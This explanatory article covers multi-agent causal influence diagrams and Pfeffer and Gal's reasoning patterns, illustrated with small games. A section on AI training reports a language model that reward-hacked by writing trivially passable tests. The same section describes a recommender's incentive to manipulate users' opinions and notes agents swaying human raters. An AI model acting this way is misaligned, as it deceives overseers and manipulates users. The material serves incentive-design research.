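# Incentives in causal influence diagrams: choosing an action for its effects on others

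## Diagrams of decisions made by several agents

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent chance events, choices and what the decision-maker values, and its arrows show which nodes depend on which. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) does the same for several decision-makers, or agents, each with its own information and aims. It is one way to represent a game, which in game theory is a situation where how well each agent does depends on what the others choose. In a causal influence diagram, the arrows represent causes, so a reader can use the graph to work out what would happen if someone intervened.

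Game theorists usually ask what a rational agent would do, but a prior question is why the agent should prefer one action to another. An action may be worth taking because it directly changes what the agent gets, or because it influences what someone else does, which can happen in several ways. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, sorted the possible reasons into four kinds and argued that there are no others if the agents' play meets one condition. Their argument uses tools from probability and game theory, most of which are older than the paper.

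### From decision trees to games

Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the first use of influence diagrams to 1973, when analysts were modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and trying to value information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The standard tool was the decision tree, which branches at every choice and chance event, but the region had far too many possible scenarios for a tree to cover. The analysts first used influence diagrams to get smaller trees that needed fewer probability estimates, then found that the diagrams also helped them talk to experts and policy makers. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, a reprint of their founding 1980 paper, give this second use the most prominence. They open by complaining that mathematical formalisms are a poor way to communicate with the many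 people who have no training in them.

These diagrams had one decision-maker. Ross Shachter pointed out in 1986 that they could include more, but the idea was little developed until Koller and Milch (2001) defined the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*. Koller and Milch (2003) is the journal version, published under the same title.

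Koller and Milch used multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) to reduce the computation needed to solve games. Suppose a road is being built from north to south through empty land, and each plot owner along it must choose what to build when the road arrives. Each owner knows something private about the plot and can see the two buildings just to the north, so each decision node has at most three incoming arrows. The diagram therefore grows in proportion to the number of plots, while the game tree grows exponentially. With four plots and three types of building, the tree already has 6,561 end points, and a table of every combination of strategies would need about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. By using the diagram to break the game into small pieces, Koller and Milch solved the case of 34 plots in about an hour and 21 minutes. They concede that a naive MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree when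 earlier moves determine which later decisions arise.

### Two neighbours and a tree

Koller and Milch introduce their diagrams with a story. A tree in Bob's yard blocks Alice's view of the ocean. Alice could poison the tree, which might make it sick. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor to lower the chance that it dies over the winter. In the original story, Alice also decides whether to build a patio, which this example leaves out. The numbers in this table are invented, because Koller and Milch give none.

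| Node | Kind | Arrows come from | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | Alice's decision | nothing | poison the tree or leave it alone |
| Sick | chance | Poison | probability of sickness 0.8 with poison, 0.1 without |
| Doctor | Bob's decision | Sick | call the doctor or don't |
| Dead | chance | Sick, Doctor | a sick tree dies with probability 0.9 untreated, 0.3 treated; a healthy tree survives |
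| Alice's payoff | utility | Poison, Dead | +10 if the tree dies, −3 if she used poison |
| Bob's payoff | utility | Doctor, Dead | −10 if the tree dies, −3 if he called the doctor |

By convention, chance nodes are drawn as ovals, decisions as rectangles and utilities as diamonds. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. A chance node has a probability for each of its values, given each combination of its parents' values. A utility node's value is a number determined by its parents' values, and no arrows leave the node. If an agent has several utility nodes, its total utility is their sum.

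Arrows into a decision node are information edges, which show what the agent knows when deciding. Some authors draw them dotted to distinguish them from other arrows. The arrow from Sick to Doctor means that Bob sees the state of the tree before he decides. There is no arrow from Poison to Doctor, so he does not see what Alice did.

A decision rule assigns to each thing the agent may observe a probability distribution over its actions. Bob's rule therefore has two parts, a probability of calling the doctor when the tree is sick and another for when it is healthy. Alice observes nothing, so hers is a single probability of using the poison. An agent's strategy is the set of its decision rules, one for each of its decisions. Once every agent has a strategy, a decision node works just like a chance node, and the whole diagram turns into a Bayesian network, a graph from which one can compute the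 probability of any combination of events by multiplying along the arrows. Write A for Alice's rule and B for Bob's, and let p, s, c and d stand for the values of Poison, Sick, Doctor and Dead. Then

P(p, s, c, d) = A(p) × P(s | p) × B(c | s) × P(d | s, c).

An agent's expected utility is its payoff in each combination, weighted by that probability and summed.

If the tree is sick and Bob does nothing, it dies with probability 0.9 and his expected payoff is −9. If he calls the doctor, he expects −3 from the remaining risk and pays 3, for a total of −6, so he calls. If the tree is healthy, calling costs him 3 and gains him nothing, so he doesn't call.

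Given Bob's rule, a tree that Alice poisons dies with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. That chance is worth 2.4 to her, and the poison costs 3, so she expects −0.6. If she leaves the tree alone, it still sickens and dies with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and she expects 0.3. She therefore leaves it alone. If Bob never called a doctor, she would poison the tree, because she would expect 4.2 from poisoning it and 0.9 from leaving it alone. Bob's willingness to pay for a doctor thus deters Alice from poisoning his tree, even though he doesn't know about the threat.

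The pair of strategies just found is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can raise its expected utility by changing only its own strategy. It is the only one here, because Bob's rule is best for him whatever Alice does. Some games have more than one equilibrium. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In other games, such as a penalty kick, the players randomise in the only equilibrium, which is why decision rules assign probabilities to actions. Every MAID with perfect recall, where agents never forget what they did and knew earlier, has at least one equilibrium. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) notes that a somewhat weaker condition is enough.

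Starting with Bob worked because of what Koller and Milch call strategic relevance. One decision strategically relies on another if the agent making it needs to know the decision rule at the other to find the best rule for their own. Alice's decision relies on Bob's because she would poison the tree if Bob's rule were never to call the doctor. Bob's decision does not rely on Alice's because, once he has seen the tree, its chances no longer depend on how it got that way.

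### What one observation tells about another

The last point, about the tree's chances, applies a general test called d-separation, which shows from the graph alone whether learning one node's value could give any information about another, given what one has already observed. To use the test, one finds the paths between the two nodes, ignoring which way the arrows point, and then checks how the arrows meet at each node along the way. They can meet in three ways.

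In a chain, all the arrows point the same way, as in Poison → Sick → Dead. Under Bob's rule, the tree dies with probability 0.24 if Alice has poisoned it and 0.03 if she has not, so learning whether she poisoned it gives information about whether it will die. Observing the middle variable blocks the chain, so somebody who already knows that the tree is sick puts its chance of dying at 0.3 whether or not Alice poisoned it.

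In a fork, arrows run from the middle variable to the other two. For example, a hard frost bursts pipes and kills geraniums. A burst pipe in the morning makes it more likely that the geraniums are dead, although the pipe didn't kill them. Someone who read the thermometer overnight learns nothing more about the geraniums from the pipe, so observing the middle variable blocks a fork as well.

A collider is a node at which two arrows meet head to head, and it behaves the opposite way, because observing it can make two independent causes dependent. Suppose a kitchen lamp stays dark if its bulb has blown or the power is out, and that these are independent events, each with a probability of 0.1 on a given evening. Until somebody tries the lamp, a blown bulb is no evidence about the power. The probability that the lamp stays dark when somebody flips the switch is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If it does,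 the probability of a power cut rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If they then find that the bulb has blown, that explains the dark lamp, and the probability of a power cut falls back to 0.1. If the bulb is sound, a power cut is certain. Observing an effect further downstream can also make the causes dependent, as when a child calls from the kitchen that it's dark in there.

A set of observed nodes blocks a path if the path has a chain or a fork whose middle node is in the set, or a collider where neither it nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two nodes, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the observations, whatever numbers we put into the diagram. If some path stays open, the two nodes are dependent for at least one choice of numbers, though perhaps not for the one in use. For example, the arrow from Poison to Sick creates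 no dependence if the poison is harmless.

### When the arrows are causes

In equilibrium, Bob calls the doctor exactly when the tree is sick. A passer-by who sees the doctor's van outside can therefore raise the probability that the tree is sick from 0.1 to 1. If a cousin of Bob's sends the doctor as a birthday present instead, the probability stays at 0.1.

A graph with the arrow reversed, from Doctor to Sick, can reproduce the correlation between the two perfectly. But it gives the wrong answer about the cousin's present, because it implies that tree doctors make trees sick. A causal diagram must answer questions of this second kind correctly, while an ordinary Bayesian network only has to get the correlations right. An intervention that sets the node Y to the value y from outside is written do(Y = y). To compute its effect, one cuts the arrows that lead into Y, fixes Y at y and leaves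 every other probability in the diagram as it was. In a causal diagram, the result is what would actually happen.

The arrows in the original influence diagrams did not have to be causal, although the word "influence" suggests causes. O'Reilly's *Influence Diagrams*, a textbook appendix, reports that by 2004 Howard was using the term "relevance" instead. MAIDs are partly causal. As Hammond and colleagues explain, the diagram treats an agent's decision as an intervention, because the agent sets it, but the arrows among the other nodes need not be causal. A MAID is therefore enough to work out what would follow if Alice used the poison, but not what would follow if a fungicide cured the tree.

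David Heckerman and Ross Shachter proposed early on to join influence diagrams to the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Later authors defined causal influence diagrams on this basis, for a single agent, and used them to determine which incentives an agent acquires by optimising a given objective. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, aimed in part to extend this work to several agents, and the 2023 paper completed the extension with models called causal games.

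Having several agents does add a difficulty. Suppose the doctor's fee rises from 3 to 7. With a sick tree, Bob now expects −10 if he calls and −9 if he doesn't, so he stops calling. If Alice learns of the new fee before she decides, she poisons the tree. The change in Bob's payoffs has altered Alice's decision, even though no path of arrows leads from his payoff node to her decision. The arrows in a MAID show how events depend on one another once the strategies are fixed, but not how the strategies depend on the payoffs. Hammond and colleagues address this by adding a node for each decision rule and a node for the parameters of each of the other nodes, with arrows among these new nodes. The effect of an intervention then also depends on whether it comes before or after the agents settle on their strategies. If the fee rises without Alice's knowledge, she leaves the tree alone as before.

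### When an agent has a reason to care

Alice prefers leaving the tree alone to poisoning it, by 0.3 to −0.6. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, give the general definition. Take a decision D that belongs to agent A, and hold the strategies of the other agents fixed. The decision is motivated if there is some observation q that A might have made, and some pair of actions d₁ and d₂, such that

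EU(d₁ | q) ≠ EU(d₂ | q),

where EU(d | q) is the utility A expects from taking action d after observing q. (If A has other decisions to make as well, one has to hold its rules for those fixed too, or the expectation has no definite value.) One such observation is enough. An agent who cares what it does on Mondays and is indifferent for the rest of the week has a motivated decision. At an unmotivated one the agent might as well toss a coin, whatever it has seen.

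Whether a decision is motivated depends on the numbers. If the poison cost Alice 2.1 instead of 3, the graph would be the same, but she would expect 0.3 whether or not she used it, so she would have no reason to prefer either action. Motivation also depends on the other agents' strategies. With the cost at 2.1, Alice would care a great deal about her choice if Bob never called the doctor. So no graph can guarantee that an agent cares what it does, though some graphs guarantee that it doesn't. If the two arrows that leave Poison were removed, for example, no choice of numbers would give Alice a reason to prefer one action to the other.

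Pfeffer and Gal's question lies between these cases. They ask what must be true of the diagram for an agent to care which action it takes, and they answer with four reasoning patterns. Each pattern is a set of paths in the diagram that represents one kind of reason for preferring an action.

- **Direct effect:** the action reaches the agent's own utility along a path of arrows that passes through nobody else's decision.
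- **Manipulation:** the action changes what another agent stands to gain, and thereby what that agent chooses, with no deceit implied.
- **Signalling:** the action lets another agent infer something that the actor knows.
- **Revealing-denying:** the action changes how much another agent can find out about some fact, which the actor need not know.

A decision that belongs to at least one of these patterns is called effective, and the central claim is that every motivated decision is effective. Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, state this equivalently as the claim that if a decision belongs to none of the four patterns, the agent's choice there has no effect on its utility. For the converse, Pfeffer and Gal show only that where a pattern is present, some choice of numbers makes the agent care. The case of the 2.1 poison rules out a stronger result. The central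 claim also assumes that the agents play what Pfeffer and Gal call well-distinguishing strategies, in which an agent treats two observations differently only where the difference matters to its own utility.

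## Direct effects on what the agent values

Using the poison lowers Alice's payoff by 3, whatever Bob does about the tree. In the diagram, an arrow runs straight from her decision to her payoff, which is the simplest case of a direct effect. More generally, the pattern is present when a path along the arrows leads from a decision to one of the same agent's utility nodes without passing through anyone else's decision.

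Alice's decision has two such paths. One is the arrow for the cost, and the other is Poison → Sick → Dead → Alice's payoff, since the poison may kill the tree if nobody treats it. A third path, Poison → Sick → Doctor → Dead → Alice's payoff, fails the test because it depends on Bob's decision when he sees a sick tree. One qualifying path is enough, so Alice's decision has a direct effect even though Bob can undo much of what she does.

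The word "direct" is a little misleading. As Antos and Pfeffer explain in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games*, an action can have a direct effect on a payoff without determining it, and other things can affect the payoff too. The poison fails to sicken the tree one time in five, and a sick tree sometimes survives. A direct effect can also take a long time, since the path may run through any number of chance events. Someone who plants an acorn because she wants an oak to stand there in a hundred years is acting for a direct effect, although a squirrel may eat the acorn.

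### The agent's own later decisions

The test is less clear when the agent makes another decision along the way. Antos and Pfeffer describe direct effect in prose as influence on one's own utility that does not go through another agent's decision, and their *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (2008) uses nearly the same words. Both descriptions let the path run through the agent's own later decisions, but the procedure Antos and Pfeffer give for finding the pattern accepts only a path with no decisions on it.

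The procedure is a better guide than the prose, which Antos and Pfeffer offer as an informal summary. They refer readers to Pfeffer and Gal for the formal definitions, which they say their procedures follow explicitly. The stricter test also makes sense because an arrow into a decision represents only the information available when that decision is made.

Suppose Maya buys fish on Monday, and on Tuesday she looks in the fridge and decides whether to cook it or order a pizza. Her dinner depends on what she bought as well as on what she does on Tuesday, so the diagram has a path from the purchase to the dinner that bypasses Tuesday's decision, and the purchase passes the strict test. Suppose the shop also lets her choose between a blue bag and a green one. She will see the bag on Tuesday, so an arrow runs from the choice of bag to Tuesday's decision, and a path continues from there to her dinner.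 No other path connects the bag to anything she values. The colour would matter only if she used it to decide whether to cook, which Pfeffer and Gal rule out by assuming well-distinguishing strategies. The looser wording would count the bag as a direct effect. The central claim would still hold, but the pattern would include choices that cannot matter.

Some actions matter only because of what the agent will know later. If Maya writes the use-by date on the packet, the note helps her only by informing her decision on Tuesday. Antos and Pfeffer's procedures for signalling and revealing-denying can detect such cases because they accept any later decision, including the agent's own. In their paper on helping humans, Antos and Pfeffer remark that the two players in revealing-denying may be the same person, who is then gathering information for her own use.

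### Caring what happens to somebody else

Suppose Ruth can put up a flood barrier that protects her neighbour's house but not her own. Putting it up reduces her utility by 2 and lowers the probability that the house floods from 0.6 to 0.1. The house staying dry adds 5 to her utility. If she does nothing, it stays dry with probability 0.4, so her expected utility is 0.4 × 5 = 2. If she puts up the barrier, her expected utility is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, a gain of 0.5.

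Ruth acts for her neighbour's sake, but her reason is a direct effect and not a way of influencing him, because the path Barrier → Flooded → Ruth's payoff has no decision on it. The barrier works without the neighbour doing anything, even if he is abroad and never hears of it. The patterns sort reasons by the route along which an action reaches what the agent values, and the route is the same whether Ruth values her own comfort or somebody else's house. It would also be the same for someone who, out of spite, wanted the house to flood.

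Ruth's concern has to appear in her own utility node. Her neighbour may have a utility node too, but no arrows leave utility nodes, so her payoff can depend on something that happens to him, such as the flood, but not on his payoff. If a modeller leaves out the arrow from Flooded to Ruth's payoff, the diagram describes a Ruth who doesn't care about the house, and the only direct effect left is the cost.

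If the neighbour sees the barrier and stops stacking sandbags, part of Ruth's effect passes through his choice and is no longer direct.

### What an agent would like to know or control

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) studies four concepts in causal influence diagrams with one agent and one decision. They are easy to confuse with direct effect because the tests for them also check for paths. Direct effect is a property of the decision, a reason why it matters to the agent, while each of the four concepts is a property of some variable X in the diagram, such as whether the agent would gain by observing X. Two of the concepts are older, value of information (1966) and value of control (1986). The paper introduced the other two, response incentives and instrumental control incentives.

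Including a river in Ruth's problem lets us show all four. Suppose the river runs high with probability 0.6 and low otherwise. The house never floods when the river is low. When it is high, the house always floods without the barrier and floods one time in six with it. The overall probability of flooding is still 0.6 without the barrier and 0.1 with it.

A variable has value of information if observing it before deciding could raise the agent's expected utility. If Ruth could read a gauge, she would put up the barrier only when the river is high. She would save the cost of 2 on the 40% of occasions when the river is low, raising her expected utility from 2.5 to 3.3.

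A variable has value of control if the agent could get higher expected utility by choosing how the variable behaves. If Ruth could keep the river low, she would need no barrier and her expected utility would be 5. Ruth has no such power, but the definition doesn't require it.

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal decision rule responds to it, meaning that an intervention on the variable would sometimes change the action. Once Ruth has the gauge, the river has a response incentive, because under any optimal rule she puts up the barrier when the river is high and leaves it down when the river is low. Without the gauge, she cannot respond to the river.

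An instrumental control incentive on X is present if the agent's action matters through its influence on X. To check for one, suppose that the agent takes its best action but that X behaves as it would have under some other action d. Write U for the agent's utility, Xd for the value that X would take under d, and U(Xd) for the utility when X takes that value while the agent's actual action stays the same. The incentive is present for an agent who has observed o if, for some d and every optimal decision rule,

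E[U(Xd) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Without the gauge, Ruth's best action is to put up the barrier, and she expects 2.5. If she paid for it but the house flooded as often as without it, she would expect 0.4 × 5 − 2 = 0. She therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the flooding, but not on the river, whose level is the same with or without the barrier.

The graph alone shows which of these are possible. The tests use requisite observations. An observation is requisite if it is not d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Any observation that is not requisite is useless for making the decision.

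| Concept | Possible for X if and only if |
|---|---|
| Value of information | X is not downstream of the decision, and would be a requisite observation if one added an arrow from X to the decision |
| Response incentive | a directed path runs from X to the decision after one deletes the information edges from observations that are not requisite |
| Value of control | a directed path runs from X to a utility node after the same deletion |
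| Instrumental control incentive | a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node |

A variable can have a response incentive without having value of information, as in an example from Everitt and colleagues. A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades, and the model sees each applicant's high school and gender. In this invented population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects grades. Gender affects none of these. Race has no value of information because the model already observes the high school, which blocks the chain from race to grades. But there can be a response incentive on race, since race affects the school and an accurate model uses the school. If there is one, every optimal model would sometimes predict a different grade for the same applicant had the applicant's race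 been different. Hiding the high school from the model removes the response incentive, but race can then have value of information, because the model no longer observes anything that blocks the chain from race to grades.

### Why a path shows only that an incentive is possible

The instrumental control incentive is the closest of the four concepts to direct effect. With one agent and one decision, there can be an instrumental control incentive on every variable along a path that shows a direct effect.

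The two tests can disagree when there are several agents. Fixing Bob's decision rule leaves Alice's decision as the only one in the diagram. The test for instrumental control then finds that she may have an incentive to control whether Bob calls the doctor, along the path that does not count as a direct effect. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), which describes a software library that computes both, accordingly treats reasoning patterns as a separate concept for diagrams with several agents.

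Both directions of the path test need a proof. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, then either the action cannot change X or X cannot change the utility. Giving X the value it would have had under another action then makes no difference, so no set of numbers in the diagram can produce an incentive. If there is such a path, the proof needs at least one set of numbers that produces the incentive. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), a forerunner of the 2021 paper, uses a simple construction for a related test. Every variable is 0 or 1, X is a fair coin flip, and each later variable on the path copies the one before it, so the value of X reaches the utility unchanged.

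Few real situations are like that. If Ruth's barrier lowered the probability of flooding only from 0.6 to 0.599, the graph would be the same, but her influence on the flood would be worth 0.005 to her instead of 2.5. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives, and that whoever draws the diagram must already know which variables affect which.

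A missing path is more informative than an existing one because, if the diagram is right, it rules out an instrumental control incentive. Everitt and colleagues apply this to a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The system may therefore have an incentive to change those opinions, perhaps because a more emotional user is easier to predict. It has no instrumental control incentive on the user's original opinions because it cannot affect them, even though controlling them could be valuable.

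The proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. No path then runs from the changed opinions to the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on originally. If its predictions include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, the problem returns.

### Which future states a training objective gives reason to control

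*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same test to analyse a way of training AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Ordinarily, the agent learns to maximise the reward for its present action plus the rewards it expects later. This can teach it to prepare a reward hack, a way of collecting reward without doing what its designers wanted. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass.

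MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on the reward for its own step. So that the agent still does things that pay off later, an overseer estimates how useful the action will be in future, and this approval forms part of the immediate reward. If the agent takes action a in state s at step i, MONA trains it to maximise

rI(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rA(sᵢ, aᵢ),

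where rI is the ordinary reward for that step and rA is the approval. Ordinary training has no approval term, and instead adds to rI the rewards expected from the next state, sᵢ₊₁, onwards.

Farquhar and colleagues' theorem is about control incentives, a term that *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) had already used with the same path test. When a MONA agent chooses aᵢ, it has control incentives on the current state and both parts of the current reward, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent also has them on all later states and rewards, because its later rewards count towards the choice of aᵢ. The path aᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → rᵢ₊₁ then ends in a utility node, so the agent may gain by steering the next state. Under MONA, the later reward does not count, so the path does not end in a utility node. In the programming experiment, the model therefore gains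 nothing at the first step from making the second step easy.

The current state is an odd item on the list. In the paper's equations, the agent sees sᵢ and then chooses aᵢ, so no path leads from the action back to the state, and the test for instrumental control should exclude it. The state does have value of control, which better fits Farquhar and colleagues' informal explanation that the agent could do better by controlling the variable directly. The result about later states holds for both concepts, since under MONA no path leads from them to a reward that counts toward the agent's objective.

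The experiment's results fit the theorem. Across ten training runs with each method, the MONA model earned less measured reward, but its code did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

The result depends on the overseer giving approval without seeing how the action turned out. If the overseer waits for the outcome, there is a path from the action through the next state to the approval, and Farquhar and colleagues found that hacks over several steps can occur despite the short-sighted training. The theorem also covers only the incentives that the training objective creates. A model might still carry out a long plan for another reason, such as a character its developers instilled in it. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear.

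A MONA agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. In Farquhar and colleagues' diagram, the approval is part of the reward, so this influence counts as a direct effect. If the diagram instead showed the rater as a second agent with her own decision, the influence would pass through that decision, and one would have to look for it among the other three patterns.

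## Changing what another agent stands to gain

When Alice poisons the tree, she gives Bob a reason to call the doctor, because calling is worth the fee only if the tree is sick. Pfeffer and Gal call this pattern manipulation. Alice would much rather not give him this reason, because poisoning the tree would be worthwhile if he never called. Manipulation can therefore be a reason against an action as well as for it.

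Let A make decision D, and let B make decision E. A's decision involves manipulation of B if the diagram has three directed paths:

- from D to E, so that B can respond to what A does;
- from E to one of A's utility nodes, so that A cares how B responds;
- from D to one of B's utility nodes by a route that avoids E, so that A's action changes what B stands to gain.

In the tree story, the paths are Poison → Sick → Doctor, Doctor → Dead → Alice's payoff, and Poison → Sick → Dead → Bob's payoff.

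The route to B's utility must not pass through E, because anything B sees could affect B's payoff through B's choice. Suppose Bob called the doctor whenever Alice hung blue curtains. The curtains would affect his payoff, because he would pay for the doctor, but they would give him no reason to call.

Antos and Pfeffer's procedure for finding the pattern adds conditions about third parties. The path from D to E must contain no other decisions. If A's action reached B only through C's decision, C would be the agent responding to A, and the test would apply to C instead. The other two paths may pass through other decisions as long as these are effective, because an agent with no reason to prefer any action would not pass the influence on.

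Antos and Pfeffer's one-sentence summary elsewhere describes manipulation as a case where A cannot influence its own utility directly, but their procedure does not require this. In their example of a principal who offers an agent a price for a task, every decision has a direct effect, and the principal's offers also manipulate the agent, because a higher price makes high effort more attractive.

### A tool for the worker

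An employer can spend 4 on a tool that cuts a worker's cost of effort from 5 to 1. The worker sees whether she has bought it and then decides whether to work. If he works, the employer earns 10, out of which she pays him a wage of 3.

| | Worker makes the effort | Worker does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer buys the tool** | employer 3, worker 2 | employer −4, worker 0 |
| **Employer does not** | employer 7, worker −2 | employer 0, worker 0 |

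Write Δ for the worker's payoff from effort minus his payoff from doing nothing. Then

Δ(no tool) = 3 − 5 = −2 and Δ(tool) = 3 − 1 = 2.

The worker works if he has the tool and not otherwise, so the employer gets 3 by buying it and 0 by not buying it. The direct effect of the purchase is a loss of 4. She buys the tool only because it changes the worker's choice, and that change is worth 7 to her.

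The purchase gets the worker to make an effort because it changes the sign of Δ. If the employer gave him 5 before he decided, he would have 5 without effort and 3 with it, so Δ would still be −2 and he would still not work. Yet the diagram for the gift has all three paths, because he sees the gift, it raises his payoff, and his effort matters to the employer. As with direct effects, the paths show only that the reason is possible. A bonus of more than 2 that he received only if he made the effort would change the sign, as the tool does.

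### What fails when a path is missing

Suppose a client pays the employer a fixed fee whether or not the work gets done, and also pays the worker's wage. The worker's effort then no longer affects the employer's payoff. He would still work if she bought the tool, but buying it would leave her 4 worse off, so she doesn't.

Now suppose the tool is useless and the cost of effort stays at 5. The worker can see the tool, and the employer wants him to work, but there is no longer a path from the tool to his payoff. He loses 2 by working with or without the tool, so he doesn't work and the employer doesn't buy it.

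If the wage in this case is 5, the worker is indifferent and could adopt the rule of working only when he sees the useless tool. The employer would then get 10 − 5 − 4 = 1 by buying the tool and nothing otherwise, so she would buy it, and neither would gain by changing strategy. Pfeffer and Gal's assumption of well-distinguishing strategies excludes this equilibrium, because the worker's choice depends on a tool that doesn't affect his payoff. Without that assumption, the employer would have a reason to make a purchase that changes nobody's incentives.

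The path from the tool to the worker's decision disappears if he has to decide whether to work before he can find out whether the employer bought it. Let e be the probability that he works. The employer expects 7e − 4 if she buys the tool and 7e if she doesn't, so she never buys it. The worker can infer this, and he would lose 2 by working without the tool, so in the only equilibrium she doesn't buy it and he doesn't work.

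Both would prefer the outcome with the tool, where she gets 3 and he gets 2. They cannot reach it because, if he trusted her and worked, she would do better by keeping the 4 instead of paying for the tool. She would then get 7 and he would get −2. The tool would lower his costs as much as before, but he cannot respond to it, so the employer has no reason to pay for it.

### Observation and empty threats

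Letting the worker see the tool again makes the good outcome possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose his rule is never to work, with or without the tool. The employer would lose 4 by buying it, so she doesn't, and his rule does him no harm because he would not want to work without the tool anyway. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on his refusing to work if she did buy the tool, even though working would then benefit him. He does not have to refuse every time. If he would work with probability w on seeing the tool, the employer's expected gain from buying it is 7w − 4, so she has no reason to buy unless w is above 4/7.

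Game theorists call such a refusal a non-credible threat, meaning one that a rational agent would not carry out. Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfect equilibrium to exclude these threats in game trees, and Hammond and colleagues defined it for MAIDs in 2021. A set of strategies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, where a subgame is a part of the diagram that one can solve on its own. A subgame that contains two nodes must contain every node on any directed path between them. If it contains a decision, it must also contain every node whose probabilities or decision rule could affect the best choice there. Each subgame also has fixed values for any outside nodes with arrows into it.

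Once the worker sees whether he has the tool, he can choose well without knowing the employer's decision rule, so his decision belongs to a subgame that excludes hers. This subgame has one version with the tool and one without. With the tool, he gets 2 by working and 0 by refusing, so refusing is not an equilibrium in that version. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the employer buys the tool and the worker works if and only if he has it.

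Hammond and colleagues give the example of two self-driving taxis that choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one. Each does worse if both choose the same hotel. The first taxi manipulates the second in the technical sense, because parking at the expensive hotel makes that hotel less attractive to the second. If the first is already there, the second gets 3 at the cheap hotel and 2 at the expensive one. But if the second taxi's rule is to go to the expensive hotel regardless, the first does best to choose the cheap one. The game has three equilibria without randomising, and only one is subgame perfect. The paper also shows that a diagram may have more subgames than the corresponding tree, so subgame perfection can exclude equilibria in the diagram that it allows in the tree.

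Subgame perfection is a weaker requirement when the worker's information is unreliable. Suppose he doesn't see the tool itself but gets a report that is wrong one time in ten. His best choice now depends on how often the employer buys, so any subgame that contains his decision also contains hers, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. There is again an equilibrium in which the employer doesn't buy the tool and the worker makes no effort. This time it involves no empty threat, because if the employer never buys, any report that the tool has arrived must be mistaken, and the worker is right to ignore it.

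Buying the tool for certain, however, is no longer an equilibrium. The worker would know the tool was there whatever the report said, so he would always work, and the employer could save the 4 by not buying it. There is still an equilibrium close to the original one, in which the employer buys nine times in ten, and the worker always works after a good report and works two times in seven after a bad one. Her expected payoff is then 2.5 whether she buys or not.

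Hammond and colleagues define a second refinement, trembling-hand perfection, which requires each strategy to remain a best response when the other agents occasionally make mistakes. If the worker can see the tool, this requirement also excludes his refusal, because the employer might buy the tool by accident and he would then lose 2 by refusing. It doesn't exclude refusal by a worker who relies on the faulty report, because a report that the tool has arrived is more likely to be false than true as long as the employer buys by accident less than one time in ten.

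Even a perfect view of the tool is not enough to persuade the worker if the employer can undo the purchase. Suppose she can return the tool for a full refund after he has committed to the job. She would get 7 by returning it and 3 by keeping it, so she would return it. The worker foresees this and refuses. For the same reason, he would not believe a promise to buy the tool later.

### Threats and deterrence

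The employer could also get the worker to work if she could bind herself to fine him 5 for refusing. Without the tool, he would then get −5 by refusing and −2 by working, so he would work. The fine has the same three paths as the tool and changes the sign of Δ in the same way. But the tool leaves him 2 better off than if she had done nothing, while the fine leaves him 2 worse off.

Deterrence follows the same pattern, with the aim of stopping somebody from acting. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, model a deterrer that has threatened to retaliate if attacked. The deterrer decides whether it will really retaliate or is bluffing, and its adversary decides whether to attack.

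| | Adversary attacks | Adversary does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterrer will retaliate** | both −1,000 | deterrer 1, adversary −1 |
| **Deterrer is bluffing** | deterrer −1, adversary 1 | both 0 |

If the adversary cannot tell whether the deterrer is bluffing, there are two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In one, the deterrer will retaliate and the adversary does not attack. In the other, the deterrer is bluffing and the adversary attacks. The deterrer's choice affects how much the adversary would lose by attacking, but no path leads from that choice to the adversary's decision, so the deterrer is not manipulating the adversary. The diagram gives no reason to expect one equilibrium rather than the other.

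If the adversary can see whether the deterrer has committed itself, there is a path from the deterrer's decision to the adversary's. Vonk and colleagues find three equilibria in this version. The deterrer commits itself in two of them. In the third, it does not, because the adversary would attack either way. Like the worker's refusal, this threat is not credible, since the adversary would lose 1,000 by attacking a committed deterrer and only 1 by holding back. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the deterrer commits itself, and the adversary attacks if and only if the deterrer is uncommitted.

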